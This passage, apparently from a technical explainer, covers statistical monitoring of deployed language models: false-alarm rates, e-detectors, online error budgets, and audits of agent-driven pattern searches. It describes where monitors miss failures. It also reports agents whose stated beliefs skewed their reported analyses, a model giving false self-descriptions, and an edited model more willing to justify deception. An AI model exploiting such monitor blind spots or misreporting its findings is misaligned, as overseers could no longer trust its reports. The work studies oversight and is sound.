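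For rare categories, it is better to have people or a more careful grader confirm every flagged reply and to test only the confirmed failures. In the self-harm example, this lowers the average from 20.7 to 0.7 and the strict cut-off from 42 to 7. The monitor then catches a tenfold increase on about half of days instead of fewer than 1%. This requires reviewing about 1,000 replies a day across the 50 self-harm streams. Pinterest's method takes less work. When an alert fires, the company labels the same content again and sends the most influential positives to experts before accepting the rise as real. That removes false alarms but can't find failures that never set off an alert.

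Reviewers who check only flagged replies can't find the defects that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production grader that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover the true defect rate from a count of zero, so reviewers also have to check a random sample of the replies that the grader passed.

### Replaying quiet periods

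The most direct check on any monitor is to replay past days when nothing was wrong, as suggested earlier for partial pooling. Over half a year of such days, the strict rule should raise eight or nine alarms. It would raise about 25 if the false alarm rate were three times what was intended, and more than 800 with the extra variation described earlier. A looser cut-off gives an answer sooner. With a cut-off of 19 failures, a single ordinary day should produce about 7 alarms, and 44 would be hard to attribute to chance. But passing at 19 is not enough, because the errors are larger further out in the tail.

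*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day periods of monitoring and found that the population stability index, a common measure of how far data have moved from a reference, often raised false alarms when a batch had fewer than about 200 samples. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a better result for a method that combines a few human labels with many machine labels. On a question-answering task, the method's false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

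The weak point of a replay is deciding which days were quiet. If the company drops every day that had an alarm, its monitor will appear to raise no false alarms. But keeping every day on which nobody noticed a problem may let in real failures, as it would have for Anthropic during most of August 2025. Someone has to pick the quiet days without looking at the alarms, using other evidence such as incident records and a human review of random replies.

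For a convincing test, the company would set the baselines and cut-offs using one period, then replay a later period that includes a holiday, a big news event and at least one grader update. At each cut-off, alarms should be no more common than the p-values imply. This should hold overall, for small streams and for each language. The company should also count the days with alarms, since 340 alarms from one grader update reflect a single mistake. If the record contains no grader update, the company can get the evidence by running the old and new graders side by side for a few weeks before it switches.

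## What changes when the same streams are checked every day

If a company keeps its familywise error rate (FWER) at 5% each day and nothing ever goes wrong, it still gets a false alarm about every 20 days. To limit the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, it could apply the Bonferroni correction to all 365,000 tests (1,000 streams on 365 days). A test would then raise an alarm only if its p-value was below 0.05/365,000, or about 1.4 in ten million. In the running example, this raises the cut-off from 25 failures to 31. A stream whose failure rate has doubled reaches 31 on only 1.3% of days, so the company would take 74 days on average to notice.

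This rule is slow because it judges each day separately. Suppose a stream has 20, 22 and 21 failures on three consecutive days. None reaches even the daily cut-off of 25, yet chance alone would produce a total of 63 or more in only about one in ten million three-day periods.

An ordinary test loses its guaranteed false-alarm rate when someone repeats it every day on a rolling total until it gives an alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on streams of scores from a language-model judge. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated with each new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, the alarm came before the change. A method designed for continuous checking raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams and detected 97% of the changes in the first dataset.

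### Average run length

Engineers who monitor a process continuously usually describe false alarms by the average run length (ARL), the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. Strict daily correction has an ARL of about 21 days in the running example. The ARL has to be calculated for all the streams together, because 1,000 streams with an ARL of 300 days each would produce more than three false alarms a day.

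A longer ARL makes detection slower, but not by much. According to a survey by Halme and Koivunen (2026), *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, the shortest achievable delay for a long ARL is roughly

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / I,

where I is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For a stream that goes from 10 failures a day to 20, I is 20 ln 2 − 10 = 3.86. Making the ARL ten times longer therefore adds only about 0.6 days (2.3/3.86) to the delay. If failures rise by only 20%, I is 0.19, and the same change adds 12 days.

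A monitor with a long ARL can also have a high chance of an early false alarm. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that raises a false alarm either at once or much later, depending on a coin toss. If the alarm comes on day 1 or day 599, each equally likely, the ARL is 300 days. Even a monitor with the same small risk every day and an ARL of 300 days has a 70% chance of a false alarm within a year.

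Some companies may want a higher risk of false alarms when monitoring starts. Ramdas compares two monitors with an ARL of 100 observations. The first has a constant 1% chance of a false alarm, and the second has a 10% chance on the first observation and a little under 1% afterwards. If the average jumps by one standard deviation immediately, the second monitor catches it on the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the first monitor. If the change comes later, the second monitor takes 11.5 observations on average to detect it, compared with 10.8 for the first. The second monitor could be a good choice on the day a company releases a new model, since Williams and colleagues found that the largest changes tended to come with new models.

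### Stopping at the first alarm

A monitor with a finite average run length (ARL) cannot guarantee control of the error rates from earlier sections. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the worst-case false discovery rate (FDR) and family-wise error rate (FWER) of such a monitor are both 100%. The worst case is taken over every pattern of changes and every rule for deciding when to stop and report.

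If nothing ever changes and the average wait for an alarm (the ARL) is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually. If the user stops at that alarm, every alarm in the report is false, so the share of alarms that are false and the chance of at least one false alarm are both 100%. A longer ARL delays the report but doesn't make it more accurate.

Running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) on each day's counts with a 10% limit keeps the FDR within that limit on any date chosen in advance. But an engineer who looks at the monitor only when it raises an alarm, then rolls back the model, is choosing the date based on the data. In a period when nothing is wrong, every such rollback will be a mistake.

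The result means that a monitor with a finite ARL can't also guarantee a low FDR to someone who can stop at any moment. It can still be useful, since real failures do occur and many of its alarms will be correct.

### Error divided by monitoring time

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that they call error over patience. It divides the error rate at the moment the user stops by the expected time until then, and takes the largest value over all patterns of changes and all stopping rules with a finite expected time:

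error over patience = largest value of (error rate on stopping / expected monitoring time).

A company that accepts an FDR of 10% over an expected 30 days needs to keep this ratio at or below 0.10/30 = 0.0033 per day. It can then stop at the first alarm, at the fifth, or when its engineers run out of time, and the FDR will be at most 10% as long as the stopping rule takes no more than 30 days on average. If the rule takes 60 days on average, the limit is 20%, and at 300 days it reaches 100%, so it no longer constrains the FDR.

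The same ratio also ensures an ARL of at least 1/0.0033 = 300 days. It still gives some protection when a few streams have changed. Suppose the company waits for five simultaneous alarms and at most two streams ever change. At least three of the five alarms must be false, so the FDR is at least 60%, and the expected wait for such a report is at least 0.60/0.0033 = 180 days.

### E-processes and e-detectors

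The company needs a measure of evidence that it can check every day. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever the company stops. It works like a series of bets in which the company starts with one dollar, bets against the null hypothesis each day, and puts all its winnings into the next bet. If nothing is wrong, the company's expected balance when it stops is at most one dollar, whatever stopping rule it uses.

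The daily factor can be the likelihood ratio from earlier sections, L = 2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰ for a count of x. An ordinary day with 10 failures multiplies the balance by 0.05, and a day with 20 multiplies it by 48. After months of ordinary days the balance would be practically zero, and if failures then rose, it would take a long time to recover.

An e-detector avoids this by adding a new dollar every day. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define it as a non-negative process whose expected value when someone stops is at most the expected number of observations until then. One version is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which adds up all the bets:

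Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ, starting from M₀ = 0.

Another is the likelihood-ratio form of CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps only the most successful bet. With the three counts above, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic rises from 48 to about 9,300 and then to about 881,000.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method, e-d-BH, keeps one e-detector for each stream and applies the e-BH rule to all of them each day, with the limit on the ratio replacing the FDR limit. In the running example, the e-detector for a lone stream must therefore reach 1,000/0.0033, or about 300,000, to raise an alarm. The stream with 20, 22 and 21 failures triggers one on the third day.

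The e-BH proof still applies, except that each e-detector's expected value is at most the expected monitoring time instead of 1. The FDR is therefore at most the limit on the ratio multiplied by that time. The streams may be dependent, but each e-detector has to remain valid for someone who can see all the streams. This would fail if, for example, one stream's counts revealed the next day's counts in another.

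The table compares the options in the running example when one stream's failure rate rises and stays high. The last row uses a version of the e-process that gives less weight to later starting days and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%.

| Rule | Time to a false alarm | Days to catch a doubled rate | Days to catch a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count of 25 | 21 days | 6.4 | 1.2 |
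| Daily count of 28 | 440 days | 19 | 1.5 |
| Daily count of 31 | 34 years | 74 | 2.2 |
| E-detectors | at least 300 days | about 4 | about 1.7 |
| E-processes | at most 5% chance, ever | about 6, after a year | about 2.6, after a year |

When a failure rate doubles and stays doubled, e-detectors catch it faster than the strict daily rule, even though their false alarms are at least 14 times rarer. They are worse at catching failures that last only a day, because it would take 33 failures in one day to raise an alarm. The e-process requires more evidence as time passes in order to keep its lifetime guarantee, but because evidence multiplies from day to day, this adds only about two days to detection after a year.

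These figures depend on a known baseline and Poisson counts. If the failure rate swings enough to double the variance of the daily counts, as in the previous section, the expected value of the daily factor L is infinite instead of 1. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the e-detectors would raise a false alarm every few days. The factor is also tuned to a doubling of the failure rate, so evidence builds up only if the rate rises by more than about 44%.

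Shin and colleagues partly solve both problems. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the company can combine versions tuned to different increases. They also construct e-detectors that need only an upper and lower bound on the data. They demonstrated this by looking for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming only that no game's margin exceeded 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, their method detected a change during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The method would still raise alarms if the average drifted for harmless reasons.

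Slow changes remain hard to catch. In a question-answering test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, the data drifted gradually. The true risk passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500.

### Simulations against CUSUM rules

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed data over 400 observations, with a 5% error limit. In the main comparison, either no stream changed or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation. Each method stopped at its first alarm. The main competing method, published by Gandy and Lau in 2013, turns CUSUM statistics into p-values and applies BH at each time step. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also ran a stricter version of it that divides the 5% by 400 to allow for the repeated checks.

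| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, change at 101 | True alarms in first report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 29 |
| CUSUM with BH | 91% | 62% | 1.2 | 12 |
| CUSUM with BH, time-adjusted | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38 |

The delay excludes runs in which the first report came before the change. This makes the unadjusted CUSUM rule look better than it is, because it reported before the change in 61% of the runs.

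E-d-BH had a smaller advantage over the adjusted rule. It was about nine observations faster and found slightly more of the changed streams, but it also used more of its error budget when nothing changed (2.7%, against 0.4%), so some of its advantage comes from being less conservative. Both E-d-BH and the CUSUM rules were also given the exact size of the shift, which a company would not know.

A team can detect a change much sooner if it doesn't need to know which streams changed. In another experiment with 50 streams, the researchers set every method to an ARL of about 1,000. When 25 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, a rule that adds up the CUSUM statistics of all streams took 8 observations on average to detect the change, while e-d-BH took 27. Combining the streams makes a broad failure easy to see but doesn't show where it is, as with the category totals in the hierarchy section.

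### Guarantees for a date fixed in advance

In the runs with no changes, the unadjusted CUSUM rule had an FDR between 4.7% and 5.4% at observations 100, 200 and 400, close to the intended 5%. The 91% figure applies to reports made at the first alarm.

E-detectors can give the fixed-date guarantee too. After t days, an unaffected stream's e-detector has an expected value of at most t, so dividing it by t gives an ordinary e-value. The company can then apply e-BH on any date it chose in advance. With a 10% limit, for a stream in the running example to be flagged on its own, its e-detector must reach 10,000 × t, which is 300,000 on day 30 and 3.65 million after a year.

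The fixed-date rule suits a report that the company always publishes on the last day of the quarter, but not an alarm that wakes an engineer. Before day 30 it is more sensitive than e-d-BH with its 30-day budget, so a team comparing only detection speed might mistakenly choose it for alarms.

### Spending an error budget

Online FDR rules treat monitoring as an endless sequence of separate tests. The company has to decide each test before the next result arrives, so it can't sort all the p-values as BH does. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) is aimed at technology companies that run thousands of product experiments every week.

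These rules start with an error budget. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds some back. A simpler rule called LORD sets its cut-offs so that their sum, divided by the number of discoveries so far, stays below the FDR limit. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) applies LORD to AI systems that test scientific hypotheses, and illustrates it with five tests and a 5% limit.

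| Test | p-value | Cut-off | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The cut-off jumps after each discovery and then shrinks. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, this rule kept the FDR near 1%, compared with 41% for a fixed cut-off of 0.05.

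LORD charges the company for every test, including those where something really is wrong. SAFFRON tries to charge only for the others. It picks a value λ, usually 1/2, and treats p-values at or below it as candidates, which cost nothing to test. It estimates the false share as

(sum of cut-offs for tests with p > λ) / ((1 − λ) × number of discoveries).

If nothing is wrong, a p-value exceeds 1/2 about half the time, so doubling those cut-offs gives the right total on average. A real failure rarely produces such a large p-value, so it rarely uses any budget. SAFFRON keeps this estimate below the FDR limit, and each discovery after the first adds (1 − λ) times the limit to the budget. The FDR proof requires the p-values of unaffected tests to be independent of each other and of the rest. *e-GAI* (2025) develops e-value versions of both rules.

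Online rules are awkward to use for daily monitoring. The 1,000 daily results arrive together, so the company has to choose an order for them, which affects the cut-offs. A persistent failure also counts as a new discovery every day, so one stream left broken for 30 days gives 30 true discoveries, enough to allow three false alarms elsewhere at a 10% limit.

### When failures are rare

The larger problem is that a company with few failures regains little of the error allowance it uses up in testing. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) note in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that anomalies usually make up less than 1% of observations. During a long quiet period, the cut-off keeps falling until the rule can hardly detect anything, which researchers call alpha-death. SAFFRON has the same problem, because its advantage over LORD appears mainly when more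 than half of the tests have real effects.

In the running example, suppose LORD has a 10% limit, uses half of it as its starting budget and follows its standard schedule. The first stream tested needs 21 failures to trigger an alarm, and the last one tested that day needs 29. After a year without alarms, a stream needs 34. A stream whose failure rate has doubled reaches that number on 0.3% of days, and one whose rate has tripled reaches it on 26%.

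Rebjock and colleagues make the rule forget. They multiply the weight of each past result by a factor δ, slightly below 1, with every new test, so old false alarms and old discoveries both fade. They also add a small constant η to the weighted number of discoveries, which prevents division by zero. The cut-off then never falls below

α × η × (1 − δ),

where α is the limit on the share of false alarms. In simulations with as few as one anomaly in 10,000 observations, the ordinary rules lost nearly all their power while the new versions kept a substantial part of it. The price was lower precision, because the limit now applies to the recent, weighted share of false alarms instead of the share over the whole history.

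If the company wants a memory of about 30 days, or 30,000 tests, and sets η to 1, the floor on the cut-off is 0.10/30,000. That requires 28 failures, the same as the daily rule with an ARL of 440 days in the table above. Rebjock and colleagues found that a fixed cut-off gave about the same trade-off between precision and power as their rules. The advantage of their method is that users can specify the precision they want in advance, without labelled examples.

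Serial dependence is a separate difficulty, because the usual proof fails if today's p-values resemble yesterday's. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction for arbitrary dependence doesn't help in an endless sequence, because the factor that divides each cut-off grows without limit. Rebjock and colleagues assume instead that each p-value depends only on the previous L, and they delay the reward for each discovery by L tests. If the dependence lasts a week, L would be 7,000, so an alarm couldn't loosen the cut-off until a week later. Their method limits a modified FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms (both weighted, with η added to the second). The method wouldn't help with a baseline that has been wrong for months.

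### A long wait or a low share

Researchers in change detection usually promise a long wait between false alarms, but Rebjock and colleagues argue that users of an anomaly detector care about the share of alarms that are real. A monitor can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose a company's e-detectors have an ARL of 300 days and catch every failure that lasts. If a new failure starts every ten days, the company gets about 37 true alarms and 1.2 false ones a year, so 3% are false. If there is only one failure a year, more than half of the same monitor's alarms are false.

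Guaranteeing a long wait between false alarms is better when failures are rare and each alarm triggers something expensive, such as a rollback. The company can check this guarantee in advance by replaying data from quiet periods, without knowing how often real failures occur. Guaranteeing that only a small share of alarms are false is more useful when there are many failures at any time and a team works through a list of alarms, particularly if it draws up the list on fixed dates. Checking this second guarantee requires a record of investigated alarms, which a company with one failure a year will need a long time to build.

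For failures that persist, the company may be able to have both a low share of false alarms and fast detection. With one failure a year, a false share of 10% requires an ARL of about nine years. By the formula above, raising the ARL from 300 days to nine years delays detection of a doubled rate by only 0.6 days, although it delays detection of a 20% rise by nearly 13 days. A nine-year ARL is hard to trust, however, because half a year of quiet days can't confirm it.

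## Searching for failures that nobody listed in advance

All the methods so far start from a list of streams, and few companies would have listed the server types or idle sessions behind Anthropic's faults. To find such failures, an analyst or an AI agent has to look through the data and propose new categories and segments, which makes it unclear how many tests to correct for.

### A family that nobody can count

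Suppose an agent reads a day's flagged replies and reports that failures are unusually common in long Portuguese conversations about tax. It has calculated only one p-value, but it would have reported a different pattern if the replies had looked different, so the family of tests includes one for every pattern it might have noticed. Without a complete list of those tests, we can't apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m, or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which sorts all their p-values.

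In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) measured how much such freedom can change a result. They gave AI agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents' instructions differed only in a short statement of belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions, with an average gap of 0.020. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

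A reader of the final report can't see this search. Across four research questions, 86% of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors, and 78% of a sample of 40 passed review by most of the human experts who checked them. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Miao and colleagues suggest estimating the family by having agents run many plausible analyses and record all the results. Their m-value is the probability that an analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the analyses by 42 human teams, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5%. A low m-value is a good reason to ask how someone arrived at a claim, but it doesn't make the claim wrong, since a localized failure would also look extreme next to the results from most other ways of dividing the traffic.

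### The worst of 200 slices

Suppose an analyst tries 200 separate slices of the traffic, each averaging 10 failures a day, and nothing is wrong in any of them. The worst slice will still have about 20 failures on an average day, so its failure rate will seem to have doubled. Testing that slice on the same day's data at the 0.01 level will produce a false alarm on 76% of days.

Testing the chosen slice on fresh data fixes this. The next day, it is an ordinary slice again, with an average of 10 failures, and it reaches the cut-off of 19 on only 0.7% of days. This holds whether the analyst looked at 200 slices or 200,000, because the second day's data played no part in the choice.

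*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes the same mistake in clinical trials, where a drug with no overall effect can seem to work in a subgroup that researchers picked from the results. Brain-imaging researchers call it "double dipping". The review also notes that splitting the data reduces power. Suppose one of the 200 slices really has doubled and stays doubled. It is the worst slice on about half of days. If the analyst picks the worst slice on one day and tests it at the 5% level on the next, they have about a 43% chance of finding the failure. Testing all 200 slices on both days' counts, with a Bonferroni correction, would find it about 65% of the time.

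So if the analyst can list the slices in advance, correcting for all of them is better than splitting the data in this example. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) describes a more flexible method for that case, which lets the analyst choose any set of hypotheses after seeing the results and gives an upper limit on how many are false discoveries. With 95% confidence, the limits for all possible sets hold simultaneously, so the analyst's choice can't invalidate them.

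The method tests combinations of hypotheses as well as single ones. For example, it may reject the claim that harassment and hate are both unchanged without identifying which has risen. An engineer who investigates both can be confident that at least one investigation is worthwhile. The method loses power on long lists. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) found that it worked well for a few dozen hypotheses but deteriorated as the number grew into the hundreds. It also can't help with an agent that invents its hypotheses as it goes, since Goeman and Solari require a finite list that someone could write down beforehand.

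### Keeping the fresh data fresh

Held-out data lose their value if the analyst keeps reusing them. Suppose the Portuguese tax pattern narrowly fails its test on held-out replies. The agent narrows the pattern to conversations on phones, then to conversations at night, and tests each version on the same replies. After 30 attempts, it has searched the held-out data much as it searched the original data, so a small p-value is now only weak evidence that the pattern is real.

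*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to use held-out data repeatedly. The analyst can do anything with one dataset but can access the held-out dataset only through an algorithm that limits what it reveals. In the version that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes, the algorithm compares the p-values from the two datasets and releases the held-out p-value, with random noise added, only if they are very different. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing new about the held-out data from most checks.

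*Chiseling* (2025) replaces the fixed split with a large group that the analyst shrinks step by step, looking only at data from people already outside it. Those still inside remain an unexamined random sample, so the analyst can test the group at any point, or test several groups in turn by dividing the permitted error between them. This uses the data more efficiently than a single split, but the analyst can never examine the current group's data for ideas and then test the group on the same people.

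A monitoring company can more easily get fresh data from the next day's traffic. That traffic can confirm failures that last but not those that end overnight, so the company could also hold back part of each day's traffic for testing. Another *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) recommends exploring only as much of the data as the researcher can spare and testing on the rest. The company should split the traffic by user or conversation, because near-identical replies in both parts would make a chance pattern seem to repeat.

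### Agents that look for patterns

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied the case where the searcher can create new data by prompting a model. They define behavior discovery as finding patterns in a model's outputs with a limited number of queries. A pattern is a claim about how often something happens under stated conditions, so one striking output isn't enough to establish it. For example, a model might draw orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat.

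Agents had five tasks, two with text and three with images. In the text tasks, they looked for dishes whose recipes were longer in French than in English, and for topics on which a model avoided hedging words. In the image tasks, they looked for biases in the colour of cats and in how often people were right-handed, and for kinds of pattern that a model could or couldn't complete by reflection. Each search had 400 to 900 queries.

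Five of the methods used an agent's judgement or raw rates instead of a statistical test. The simplest was to ask the target model to describe its own behavior. The most elaborate, the investigator agent, kept a research log and used it to choose further queries. The researchers put the false discovery rate (FDR) of these methods at roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The table gives averages for the text and image tasks, with a 10% FDR limit for the methods in the last four rows.

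| Method | False share, text | False share, image | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model describes itself | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Step-by-step search, e-BH with a fixed count | 1% | under 1% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | under 1% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Fixed evidence threshold | 1% | 1% | 7.9 | 5.9 |

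Some of the false claims sounded reasonable. When asked about itself, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 generated the claim that it struggled to reflect dense or intricate patterns, but it then succeeded on 99 of 100 fresh examples.

Adding e-BH, the rule for e-values described earlier, reduced the share of false discoveries to 2% or less on the text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on the image tasks. The researchers suggest that the excess over 10% came from hypotheses that were too vague to test properly. Part of the 36% loss of true discoveries came from splitting the queries, because the agents used half to search and half to test what they had found.

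### How DISCO regains power

The e-BH rule requires the number of hypotheses to be set in advance. A search with 900 queries in batches of 30 could test up to 30 hypotheses, so the company has to set the rule for 30. If the agent tests only 12, flagging three of them still requires each of the three to have an e-value of at least 30/(3 × 0.10) = 100. If the rule could use 12 instead, each would need only 40.

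Correcting for the number of failures the agent actually proposed is not valid, because that number can depend on luck. An agent that sees promising results may use its remaining queries on them and propose nothing new. The list is then shortest, and the standard of evidence lowest, when chance has produced large e-values.

Madras and colleagues call their solution DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with Coarsened e-processes). In each round, the agent proposes a hypothesis or returns to an earlier one, then sends a batch of new queries. DISCO converts the batch's p-value into an e-value with the formula κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the hypothesis's running evidence by this e-value. With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7.

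The agent drops a hypothesis if its evidence falls below 0.99. It also stops testing one whose evidence reaches 50, or that has had three batches. When it chooses what to test next, it sees only which broad range each hypothesis's evidence falls in, and none of the target model's replies. The number of hypotheses then can't depend on the exact evidence within a range, so e-BH can use the actual number with a small adjustment. If α is the limit used in e-BH, the researchers prove that

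FDR ≤ α × E + K × P,

where K is the largest possible number of hypotheses. P is the probability that a false hypothesis ever reaches 50, and E is the largest average evidence for a false hypothesis that stays below 50. Simulation gives both. The researchers mostly used a tighter bound calculated after each search, which holds unless a false hypothesis reaches 50. The chance of that was at most about 4% on average in the text tasks and 2% in the image tasks. They also ran a version in which the agent saw the exact evidence and summaries of failures, under a stricter bound, and the table averages the two.

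The proof assumes that the p-values are valid and have a known distribution when there is no failure, and that the model's replies don't depend on earlier queries. A fixed model meets the second assumption, but live traffic doesn't because users and system prompts change. DISCO therefore suits a company testing a model with its own prompts.

DISCO found about 60% more true patterns than a similar search that fixed the number of hypotheses in advance. It had no advantage on the reflection task, where it found about one true pattern per search and the investigator agent with e-BH found slightly more. The last row of the table shows a simpler rule, which is to report a pattern as soon as its evidence reaches 10. This rule did nearly as well as DISCO overall, but it does not guarantee a low FDR, and its FDR exceeded the limit in simulations where real patterns were rare.

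Nobody has a list of a model's true patterns, so the researchers tested each discovery on 100 new queries and counted it as true if the p-value was at most 0.05. To estimate the share of discoveries that were false, they mainly doubled the share with a p-value above 0.5, by the same reasoning as SAFFRON, the online rule from the previous section. If 2 of 10 discoveries have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 40%. The researchers used the same models for the search and the replications, so if a grader mislabels replies, the same error could make a false discovery appear to replicate.

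### Side effects of changing a model

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, searched for differences between a model before and after a change. They grouped prompts by topic and had both versions answer them. For each group, GPT-5 read about 20 replies from each version and described how they differed. Using that description, a second model scored how well each held-out reply matched each version, seeing one reply at a time without being told which version had written it. A description passed if the scores separated the two versions better than chance. BH limited the FDR to 5% across all the descriptions from one set of prompts.

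The researchers also used SAFFRON to keep a provisional list of findings during the search. After every ten provisional findings, a model summarized the themes so far and prompted GPT-5 to look for different ones. They used BH for the final decisions, so SAFFRON affected only the direction of the search.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to take on one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism. In all four runs for each persona, at least one confirmed description identified the persona from prompts about other subjects. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description.

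They then tested three real changes: training a model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts in a model's weights, and trying to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of confirmed differences for prompts about personality and values (Persona), unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Change | Held-out replies per description | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
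|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 120 | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 200 | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about entertainers, probably because one of the new facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, yet a standard test of yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. The model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong more often.

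Something may still have changed despite the zero in the last row. The study measures a difference by how often the scores rank a random pair of replies, one from each version, in the right order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 400 replies and 135 descriptions, a lone difference has to reach about 60% to pass and about 62% to pass four times in five. A confirmed description can contain wrong details, because it only has to help tell the versions apart.

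The method is best at finding changes that affect many replies. At the running example's baseline of one failure in 2,000 turns, 100 held-out replies from the changed model would have only a 5% chance of including at least one failure. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss rare failures. The search costs about nine cents per description, so the company could afford to run it after every model update, but it would still need its daily counts.

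### One test for every subgroup

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test a single null hypothesis, so they don't need to count hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a target in every subgroup above a certain size, such as 5% of cases. An auditor can choose any such subgroup, test a random case from it, and use the result to choose the next subgroup. Each case is a bet against the same null hypothesis, however many subgroups the auditor tries.

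Suppose the target is at least 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy is only 70%. A wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a right one multiplies it by 0.70/0.85 = 0.82. If accuracy is exactly 85%, the average factor is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 1, and if accuracy is higher, the average is lower, so the running evidence is an e-process. The auditor can reject the null hypothesis that the system meets the target as soon as the evidence reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Eight wrong answers in 20 cases are enough, since 2⁸ × 0.82¹² is about 25.

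In one experiment, the researchers used 448 science questions to simulate a model that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the problem was often needed only 15 to 25 questions to reject the null hypothesis. Adaptive auditors, who had to learn where to look, needed more but did much better than those who sampled evenly across subjects and levels. A second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing which category each case belonged to.

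A rejection doesn't identify the failing group. The eight wrong answers might include three from chemistry, three from genetics and two from optics, too few to show that any one group is below 85%. Together they show only that the system misses the target in at least one group. To find out which, the auditor needs a separate test on new cases, and the groups that received most of the bets are an obvious place to start.

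Whether a system passes the audit depends on the auditor as well as the system. Zhou and colleagues give the auditor a budget of cases in which to find a weak group. They then run a second test on the groups the auditor is choosing, and the system passes if the evidence shows that these groups don't fall below the target. In the chemistry experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had real failures, because they asked too few questions about the weak area. A pass implies that no subgroup is failing only if the auditor would eventually find any failure that exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

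The 20-case result also depends on failures being common. In the running example, a subgroup whose failure rate doubles goes from one failure in 2,000 turns to one in 1,000, and reaching an evidence level of 20 would take roughly 16,000 turns, even for an auditor who knew where to look. Each combination of language and product has only 2% of the traffic, so an audit with a minimum subgroup size of 5% would not cover a failure confined to one combination. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of sampling real ones, the result applies to that artificial mix, and the weak group may be rarer among real users.

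### Exploring first and confirming later

One objection to all these guarantees is that they make people explore less. The 36% loss of true discoveries supports this objection, as do the results of the reflection task, where the investigator agent found 2.3 true patterns per search without e-BH and 1.3 with it. DISCO's main version also prevents the agent from reading the replies when it decides what to test next, and odd replies often give investigators ideas. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method could allow agents to reuse data or revise their hypotheses.

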